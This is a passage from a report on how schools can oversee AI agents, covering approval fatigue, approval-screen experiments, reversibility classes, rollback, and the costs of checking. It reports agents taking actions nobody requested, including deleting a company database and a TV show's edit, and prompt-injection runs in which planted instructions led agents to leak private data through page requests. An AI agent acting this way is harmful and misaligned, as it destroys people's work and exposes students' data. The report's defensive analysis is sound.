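| 4 | Approver | The agent prepares everything and asks only for a password or for permission to send | The teacher can accept or reject |
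| 5 | Observer | The agent writes and sends the letter, and the teacher can read the log | The teacher can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, so a school could use a very capable agent at level 1. But their levels don't quite match the choices a school faces. They count an agent that must consult its user before every action as having low autonomy, even if the user only clicks "approve". A teacher who watches the agent and steps in also has more control than the observer in their scheme, who can only switch the agent off.

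Many schools will want level 4, where the agent asks for approval only when an action matters. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably recognise those actions. For example, a differentiation tag in Canvas can have the effect of streaming students by ability, even though it looks trivial.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives detailed usage figures from two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Anthropic could examine each call in context but couldn't link calls into complete tasks. The second was sessions in Claude Code, where it could follow the work from start to finish.

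For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying conversations by hand. Instead, Claude read each sampled tool call with the instructions and conversation around it, then judged what safeguards were in place, whether a person was involved and whether anyone could reverse the action. It judged that:

- 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval;
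- 73% had a person involved in some way;
- 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

These figures are reassuring, but they come from a supplier, Anthropic, which used its own model, Claude, to classify its own traffic. When Anthropic checked some of the results, it found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates may also miss some human involvement, because Claude had no access to reviews that took place later in a customer's own software.

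Even 0.8% can be many actions. It is about 8,000 tool calls in the sample, and would be eight million in a billion calls. The percentages don't show how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, and an agent that mainly writes to parents would have a much larger share of irreversible actions.

People were less involved when the work was harder. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. A long task has more steps, so users have more reason to stop approving them one at a time.

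Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose over a similar range of experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

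That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting an agent also works better for programming than for correspondence, because a programmer can test code before releasing it, while a teacher who interrupts an agent after it has written to ten families can only stop the messages it has not yet sent.

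Newer figures suggest that approval has become even more of a formality. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. In August the company made "auto mode", in which software rather than the user reviews each action, the default on several plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. An institution that wants its staff to approve actions can no longer assume that the product will prompt them, although administrators of Claude Code can set a different default.

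### Too many requests

Most permission requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test how people respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The software behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

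The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. The 13.6% may well be lower than a school would see among teachers working on their own courses, because the testers' own files were not at risk and Anthropic was arguing for a product change. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

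Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. About a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful about an agent's permission requests over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee thought that careful approval defeated the purpose of the agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

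Some people then turn off the approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. A school that requires approval for every small change may therefore end up with less supervision than one that requires it only for messages and deletions.

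### Too little information

Even an attentive person can't refuse a bad action if the screen makes it look like a good one. Suppose a teacher tells an agent to send a coach company only the names of the students on a trip. The agent builds the list from a spreadsheet that also contains medical notes, and it includes the notes in the file. It then asks the teacher for permission to send "trip_list.csv" to the coach company. The request shows the correct recipient and file name, but not the medical notes.

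Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this kind of mistake with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions. Twenty volunteers used each screen, making 240 decisions per screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
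|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The best screen more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the simplest one, and most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising that information is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the single statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8 points.

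People using the two most detailed screens also took at least twice as long as those using the simplest, and they approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. The single statement did not help when a violation depended on several linked steps; people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the statement or the log. Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. A teacher who sees one unsafe request in a hundred would probably do worse.

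### Time pressure

People are often asked to approve an agent's actions when they have the least time to review them. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left before a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything". In their survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, tiredness or the amount of text.

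Experimental evidence is more mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged tissue samples with help from an AI system, sometimes under time pressure. In about 7% of cases, they gave up a correct judgment for the system's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it may have pulled their answers further towards the error. There were few such cases and the time pressure was simulated, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. A teacher with a queue of requests at the end of the day could also approve them all unread, which the pathologists could not do.

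### Deference to a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation despite evidence against it. People are more prone to it when a system is usually right, because checking its work rarely reveals an error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

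Training people in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and could consult or ignore ChatGPT while working through six invented cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower, as NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* confirms. They averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for physicians with error-free advice, according to Patel's medical newsletter. Training school staff in AI is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself.

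Reviewers may also approve a wrong action because rejecting it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one if the correction took extra work. On most approval screens, accepting takes one click, while rejecting means working out what is wrong and then either explaining it or doing the job by hand.

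Other studies found people too sceptical of AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both members of the public and people from the United States Military Academy rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the survey suggests that many participants in the other nine had little reason to review the advice properly.

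Teachers approving actions in their own courses are also experts doing their own work, which is encouraging. But most of these experiments tested advice on a question the person could also judge alone. The pathologists, for instance, had formed an opinion first and were reluctant to change it. A teacher who asks an agent which students need a reminder has no list of their own to compare with the agent's. Writing down a few expected names before opening the agent's list might therefore help, although this is a guess.

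### Is approval a check or a way to shift blame?

Requiring a person's approval can stop some unwanted actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, calendar entries and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and all seven would have gone ahead without any check. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

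The people asked for approval often judged sensibly. About two thirds refused to let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and the same share refused to let it read private messages. Nearly nine in ten allowed it to phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but it probably looked helpful. A person may also know things about a student that no automated check could.

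Critics reply that the person often can't judge what they are approving, yet takes responsibility for it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent that recorded each step it took. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. One participant believed the agent's record that it had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket held two. The researchers conclude that such records create an "illusion of accountability".

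The same thing could happen with the essay reminder, where a list of names doesn't show who has an extension. The action log will still record that the teacher approved the message, and a parent's complaint will go to the teacher rather than to whoever designed the screen.

Anthropic also opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, saying they "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has a commercial interest in this position, since an agent that stops less often gets more work done and is easier to sell. But it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so it disagrees with supporters of approval mainly about routine actions.

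The critics are right about approvals that nobody could give competently, such as approving 200 stream placements with one click. Their argument is less convincing for a single letter, which a teacher can read in a minute and can often correct. Approval is a real check when the person has the facts, the time and the authority to refuse, which is similar to the legal test of whether human involvement is meaningful. A school can test whether its approvals meet this standard by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong request, as Anthropic did, and counting how many staff refuse it.

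### Fewer and better-placed requests

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often, at points where it matters more. If an agent has a 2% chance of error at each step, a 30-step task has about a 45% chance of containing at least one error. A person who checks only at the end may have to redo everything. With a check after every ten steps, each batch has about an 18% chance of containing an error, and a person who catches it has at most ten steps to redo.

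Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time to find and repair errors. They tested it with 48 people who supervised agents and fixed their mistakes. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This is good evidence for tasks that someone can redo, such as building a course module. It doesn't apply to sending messages, where someone has to check before the message goes out, however long that takes.

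Anthropic offers another version, in which the user reviews the agent's whole plan before work starts. The company argues in *Trustworthy agents* that people most want to judge the overall strategy. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently pay more attention to plans, though some may reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because it contains an error. A plan to "message everyone who has not submitted" can also look fine before anyone knows which students the agent will choose, so the teacher still needs to see the final list.

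Letting users set standing rules worked badly in the only test here that measured harm. Yan had one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of unrequested actions that the group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action individually. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel that any request that reached them was already acceptable, but the experiment can't confirm this.

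### Previews of recipients and changes

In Hossain and colleagues' study, just showing the exact file and recipient reduced unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 43.3%, which supports including both in a preview. For the essay reminder, a useful preview would list each student with the reason for including them and flag anyone with an extension, an excuse or a mark entered by hand. The teacher could then focus on the three doubtful names instead of all 30. Hossain and colleagues did not test a list like this, or any school task.

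However, a clearer display can also give people false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the ordinary display. The size of these effects is uncertain with so few participants, but an institution should measure how many errors a new display helps its staff catch before relying on their opinion of it.

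### A second reviewer

Software can check each action before or instead of a person. Anthropic's 89% figure is for this kind of reviewer, and it did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

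Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode checks for actions that destroy something or reach outside the user's systems. A reminder with the wrong deadline does neither, so a school can't expect auto mode to catch 89% of the school's mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues tested a reviewer that compares each action with the user's original instructions. It keeps its own record of where each file's contents came from, so it could catch medical notes in a trip list. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

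A second opinion can also make the person more careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it containing serious errors. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of its advice on each case, averaged from three other developers' models. They scored significantly higher than physicians who saw the advice alone. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the rating together, so it can't show which helped.

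All of these second reviewers were software. Schools may find it more natural to ask a colleague, as Amazon does for changes to its live systems, but a colleague can have the same fatigue and may assume the first person already checked.

### Agents that stop when unsure

An agent could also ask for help only when something is missing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that current agents do this too rarely because developers train and test them mainly on whether they finish the task. An agent that guesses a missing detail and happens to be right gets full marks, while one that pauses to ask may get none. They describe three situations in which an agent should stop:

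- It lacks information that the operation requires. If a teacher asks it to extend a deadline without giving a new date, the agent should ask for the date.
- It can't confirm the current state of things. If Canvas returns an empty list after a bulk message, the agent should check once whether the message went out, and hand over to the teacher if it still can't tell.
- It lacks authority for a commitment. If a parent asks for an exemption from an exam, the agent should get explicit approval before granting it.

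In this design, separate software enforces these pauses by checking what each operation needs, so they don't depend on the model's uncertainty. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the design blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions. It scored between 75% and 92% for usability on tasks the user had authorised, so it also hindered some legitimate work.

Software can easily detect an empty field, but if the agent picks the wrong essay for a reminder, the tool call will still contain a valid assignment number. Only the model can detect that "the essay" was ambiguous. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company warns that Claude Code may still ask at the wrong moments, and the number of questions doesn't show how often it guessed when it should have asked.

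## Which actions can be undone, and how?

Some wrong actions will get past both the agent and the person who approves them, and the damage then depends on whether anyone can undo them. A teacher can restore a deleted sentence in a draft within seconds. If the agent sends one family a message about another child's diagnosis, the school can apologize but cannot undo the disclosure.

### Three conditions for an exact undo

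Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions by how fully someone can reverse them. In their scheme, exact restoration requires three things:

- The earlier state is on record in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the change.
- The person or system responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

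Suppose an agent moves an essay deadline from Thursday to Friday by mistake. The action log shows the old date and the teacher is allowed to change it back, so the first two conditions hold. The third holds only until a student reads the new date and puts off the essay. A log doesn't guarantee the first condition, because it may show that the agent rewrote a paragraph but not include the old wording.

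*POLAR* (2026) summarises a looser definition used by researchers in automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the starting state. By that standard, changing the deadline is always reversible, since the teacher can type "Thursday" again. The stricter definition suits a school better because it takes the student into account.

### Five classes of action

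Waghmare and Sufi define five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Go ahead |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Go ahead, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask first, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
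| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action with several effects belongs in the most serious class that applies to any of them, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The details of a request can also change its class. The next table applies these definitions to six actions in a typical school. Waghmare and Sufi did not rate these actions.

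| Action | Usual class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a student's record | R0 | R4 if the agent passes the contents to someone outside |
| Editing a draft letter | R1 | R4 if no copy of the earlier wording exists |
| Moving a due date | R2 | R1 if students can't see the assignment yet |
| Changing a student's stream | R3 | R1 if the agent only edits a list of proposed moves |
| Emailing a parent | R4 | R1 if the agent only saves a draft |
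| Deleting a file | R4 | R1 if the teacher can restore a full copy, R3 if only the IT office can |

The email is the most debatable entry. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) classifies actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and counts a mistaken notification as compensatable because the sender can follow it with a cancellation. That seems right if the email gave a wrong date, but not if it revealed a medical detail. Software that receives only a request to send an email can't always distinguish the two cases, so R4 is the safer default.

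Due dates show a gap in the scheme, which classifies a change by whether someone can restore the record, even if the platform also notifies people automatically. Moving a visible due date could therefore count as R1 although 30 students have just received the new date. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary between an intended message and an incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

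### How well do the classes work?

Waghmare and Sufi used AI systems to help classify 536 tools that agents can use. They labelled 333 as having no effect. Of the 203 that change something, they judged 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of the tools and rated 148 of them again. Only 75 ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were more serious and six were milder. This was not an independent check, since Sufi is one of the authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The sample included all 31 tools labelled exactly restorable (R1), and Sufi kept only one of them in that class. An agent may use R1 tools first and tell the user afterwards, so wrongly putting a tool in this class removes the approval step.

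Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on how each school has set up its accounts, so a supplier can't give one answer for every customer.

The same problem affects the labels that many tools already have. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software, developers can label a tool "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their own classification in 118 cases. The labels also have no way to show that an action can be compensated for.

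The researchers also tested the classes as a filter on 2,158 recorded runs of an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The agent encountered planted instructions in 949 runs, and the other 1,209 were harmless. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could link 29 of those to a particular action.

| Rule for asking a person | Attack actions stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in the 1,209 harmless runs |
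|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask according to class, and watch for leaks | 29 | 1,904 |

All 11 extra attacks that the classes caught involved web pages. An agent that has seen private data can leak it by including it in the address of a page it requests. The filter therefore treats such a request as R4 unless the site is on an approved list. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the filter caught only 18 attacks. The improvement thus came from one rule about the web, which a school could adopt without the five classes.

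The filter would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, slightly more than the simpler rule, so it would not reduce approval fatigue. It also would not have prevented 29 attacks by itself, because a person would still have had to refuse each request. Nobody reran the agents to see what they would do after a refusal.

### Restoring the old version can erase a colleague's work

Restoring an earlier version of a file, like restoring a nightly backup of student records, removes whatever people have added since. If an agent edits the plan for a school trip and a staff member then adds a note about a student's allergy, restoring the version from before the agent's edit also removes the note.

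Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with four small test files and three ways of restoring them. Each result in the table was the same for all four files.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole earlier file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erased the later work | Left the file for a person to sort out | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work |
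| Someone edited the same line | Erased the later work | Left the file for a person to sort out | Left the file for a person to sort out |

In one database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. The researchers then reversed the agent's action by deleting the table. This restored the database exactly to its original state, but it also deleted the other person's row. A check that only compared the final state with the original would have passed.

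A safer method reverses a change only if the value is still the one the agent wrote. For the deadline, the software would change "Friday" back to "Thursday" only if the field still contained "Friday". If a teacher had since chosen Monday, it would leave the date alone and ask what to do. In the tests, this method preserved later changes to other rows and to the same row.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test for particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. The files were small and artificial, and no test had two people writing at the same time. The researchers do not claim that their labels are accurate across the whole list, that recovery is reliable in general, or that their system reduces harm in real use.

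### Undoing a command and undoing its consequences

Even a perfect undo restores only the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that institutions should describe what an undo does to the consequences of a command as well as to the command itself. For example, putting back an old file doesn't withdraw a version that someone has already published, and moving a student back to the right stream doesn't make up for the lessons the student missed.

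The PocketOS deletion could only be partly undone. The car rental software company got its database back, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours. Restoring the data could not make up for the time customers lost.

"Rollback" can mean correcting the agent's own memory, making up for a half-finished task, or reversing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and stored data, found a mechanism for any of these in only 27 of 435 works. The last kind is the rarest. If a supplier promises rollback, a school should ask which kind it means.

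### Snapshots before a change

A snapshot is a copy of whatever the agent is about to change. To make one useful, the software has to:

1. work out everything the action will affect;
2. copy it and confirm that the copy is complete;
3. carry out the action only after that confirmation;
4. note in the action log where the copy is;
5. check for later changes before restoring anything.

If the copy fails at the second step, the action is no longer restorable. When this happened in Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the software withheld the edit.

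A snapshot can undo only the changes that its software records. Anthropic's Claude Code saves the state of files before each prompt, and a user can return to any of the 100 most recent points in a session. But it tracks only changes made with its own editing tools, so the snapshots can't restore a folder that the agent deletes by running a command. They also usually miss edits by other sessions and by most helper agents, and by default they expire after about 30 days. Anthropic tells users to keep a separate version history as well.

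Snapshots do not capture all work. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page's formatted editor, closed the tab without saving, and reopened it. The text was gone in Chromium (the basis of Google Chrome), Firefox and Safari. Text in a plain text box that saved every change on the computer came back in all three. An agent could therefore destroy a teacher's half-written feedback just by closing a tab.

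### Version history outside the agent's reach

If an agent deletes files, an institution can restore them from a version history kept under a separate account, much as William Baude recovered his lecture notes from Dropbox. But the protection has to cover every way the agent can delete files.

Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions that customers made on its website. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent sent its command through Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data immediately. The same command made the customer's backups appear unavailable. Railway recovered the database, and it keeps its own offsite copies in case of disaster. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the interface now wait 48 hours too.

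A 48-hour window for undoing an agent's actions is short for a school. If an agent deletes a folder at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes on Sunday afternoon, before most staff are back at work. The window should outlast the longest period in which nobody is likely to check, which for some records is the summer holiday.

A backup can also fail without anyone knowing. In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a competition show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. A practice restoration might have revealed the broken backup before the edit was deleted. A school can test its backups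 by restoring a few files each term and opening them.

### Delayed sending

Gmail's "undo send" button works only during a short delay before the email is sent (Ask Leo!, *How Does “Undo Send” Work?*). The user can set this delay to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Google, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, the email cannot be recalled (University of Michigan, *Recall an Email with Undo Send*).

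Thirty seconds can help a person who spots a wrong name just after clicking "send". It does little for messages that an agent sends while the teacher is in a lesson. A school's own messaging software could use a longer delay:

1. The agent puts the messages in a queue.
2. Software compares the recipients and dates with the school's records.
3. The teacher sees the queue and can cancel any message.
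4. The software repeats the comparison just before sending, in case the list is out of date.

Delaying messages in a queue before they are sent is useful only if a person or program checks them during the delay. It is also unsuitable for urgent messages. Holding an essay reminder for an hour does no harm, but holding a notice about a gas leak could.

Some mail systems can delete a message after delivery. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives a success rate above 90% within one organisation, including for messages already read. Recall doesn't remove copies that recipients forwarded by hand. In 2023 it also couldn't recall messages sent to people outside the organisation.

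Microsoft planned to extend message recall to emails sent to other organisations from August 2026. The feature is off by default, and the receiving organisation has to list the sender's organisation as trusted, according to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026). Two schools under the same management might use it for emails between their staff, but they normally couldn't recall an email from a parent's personal mailbox.

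### Staged release

With staged release, the agent acts on a small group first and continues only if no problems appear. A school could send 20 of 500 reminders, wait an hour for replies, and send the rest if nobody reports a problem. This works well against an error that appears in every message, such as a wrong deadline, because the first 20 recipients can report it before the other 480 receive it.

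The method is much less effective against scattered errors. If 1% of the messages are wrong, there is only an 18% chance that the first 20 include one. It also depends on somebody in the first group noticing the mistake and reporting it within the hour, and it does not protect those 20 people.

As with Railway's deletions, a second route can bypass the protection. In December 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was gradually rolling out a security change. Its staff then switched off an internal testing tool through a different system, which sends changes to the whole network within seconds. The second change triggered a fault that affected customers responsible for about 28% of the company's web traffic, and service took about 25 minutes to recover (Cloudflare, 2025). No AI agent was involved, but an agent with access to both systems could make the same mistake.

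### Compensation

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a second action may compensate for the first. Database researchers formalised this in 1987 as the Saga pattern, which divides a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If something fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

An agent might move a due date, change the class calendar and then email the students. To compensate, it would email a correction, correct the calendar and then restore the original due date. The school should write down these corrective steps before the agent starts, because that reveals any action that nobody knows how to remedy. *POLAR* proposes something similar in software, where the user sees the recovery steps before approving the action.

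Yang and colleagues built TaskVM, a system that works out a recovery plan from the changes an agent has made. In automated tests, it restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. Two ordinary agents running on the same model failed in all such trials (three for one agent, five for the other) because they had no restore function. The samples are very small, but the results suggest that a capable model won't reliably undo its work unless a developer has given it a way to do so.

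Compensation can also make things worse. A correction about a private detail may draw more attention to it. The compensating action can also contain its own mistake, so it needs at least as much checking as the original action. Yang and colleagues caution that compensation counteracts an effect but does not guarantee a full rollback.

TaskVM marks which actions it can and can't reverse. Yang and colleagues had 37 participants compare it with a chat interface, keeping the agent's results the same in both. Participants felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM and trusted it more. That trust is useful only if the labels are right, and the review of Waghmare and Sufi's labels suggests that labelling actions correctly is difficult.

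### A stop control that someone has tested

A stop control limits how much there is to repair. In TaskVM, a pause takes effect at the end of the current step. If the user then changes the task, the software discards any action the agent was still preparing under the old instructions. TaskVM passed all 36 of its tests for stopping and pausing. A teacher who pauses a mailing after 120 of 500 messages also needs a list of those 120 recipients to send them a correction.

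A kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems, may have a fault of its own. Cloudflare used one to turn off its testing tool. Staff followed the written procedure and had used the switch many times, but never on that type of rule. This use exposed an error that had been in the code for years.

A school should therefore test the control on each kind of action its agent can perform, using invented students and disposable files. In each test, the school should stop the agent partway through a batch, confirm that queued actions don't run later, and produce a list of what the agent finished.

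### When is a check worth its cost?

*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends more evidence and more independent review for actions that are harder to repair. A simple formula helps to decide how much:

**Expected loss per action = p × [q × repair cost + (1 − q) × full harm]**

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, and q is the chance that someone catches the error while it can still be repaired. A review before the action lowers p, while snapshots and delays raise q. Each of these measures is worth having if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

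If a delay raises q, for instance, it saves p × (increase in q) × (full harm − repair cost). Catching an error sooner therefore saves the most when the full harm is serious and the early repair cost is low, and saves little when the repair cost is almost as large as the harm.

### Five hundred reminders

Suppose an agent writes 500 separate reminders and, on average, 1% of them (five) are wrong. Assume also that cancelling a wrong reminder before it goes out takes one minute, while one that arrives takes up 30 minutes of people's time, counting the student's worry, a parent's phone call and the correction.

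If the school sends everything immediately and catches no errors in time, the expected loss is 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 minutes per message, or 150 minutes for the batch.

If a delay with automatic checks catches 60% of the errors, it stops three of the five wrong messages. The expected loss falls to 0.01 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 30) = 0.126 minutes per message, or 63 minutes for all 500. Reading every message at ten seconds each takes about 83 minutes. The table is based on the reader finding every error.

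| Choice | Wrong messages delivered | Total cost if each does 30 minutes of harm | Total cost if each does 10 hours of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send immediately | 5 | 150 minutes | 3,000 minutes |
| Delay with automatic checks | 2 | 63 minutes | 1,203 minutes |
| Read all 500 | 0 | 88 minutes | 88 minutes |

If each wrong message causes 30 minutes of harm, reading every message before it is sent is better than sending immediately. Once the delay is in place, though, reading would prevent only two more wrong messages, which would save 58 minutes but take 83.

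Checking messages before they are sent becomes worthwhile when a wrong message would do more than about 43 minutes of harm, assuming readers catch every error. If they missed a quarter of the errors, roughly as people did with the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the threshold would rise to about 57 minutes. A slightly confusing reminder would do less harm than either threshold, but a message that reveals a child's medical condition would do far more.

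Staff spend the 83 minutes checking, but students and parents bear most of the harm from mistakes, so a school that counts only staff time will check too little. Some harms, such as giving a child's address to a parent whom a court has ordered to stay away, should not be measured in minutes.

The distribution of errors matters as well as their average number. Suppose all 500 messages come from one template, with a 1% chance that the template is wrong. The expected number of wrong messages is still five, but on average 99 batches out of 100 have no errors and the other has 500. Reading one message for ten seconds could catch the error, so reading the other 499 would add almost nothing.

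A school also has to estimate p, and an estimate from a small sample can be wrong. If staff check 100 past messages and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 15 wrong reminders in the batch instead of five.

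## Who answers for an action the system took?

When an agent sends a message that nobody can retract, someone still has to explain what happened, repair what they can and perhaps pay compensation. Suppose a teacher types, "Send Ella Brown's support plan to her parents." The plan describes Ella's dyslexia and anxiety. The agent attaches the right plan but looks up the contact details for another student, Ella Browne. The approval screen shows the file "support_plan.pdf" and the recipient "Parents of Ella B." The teacher clicks approve, and the Browne family receives the plan.

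### Four questions about one email

Asking who is responsible for this email mixes up at least four questions, and each can have a different answer.

| | Who caused it? | Who could have prevented it? | Who must explain and repair it? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Made the request and approved the email | Could have checked the address, if the screen had shown it | Reports the mistake and describes what the screen showed | Rarely, because employers usually pay for mistakes that staff make at work |
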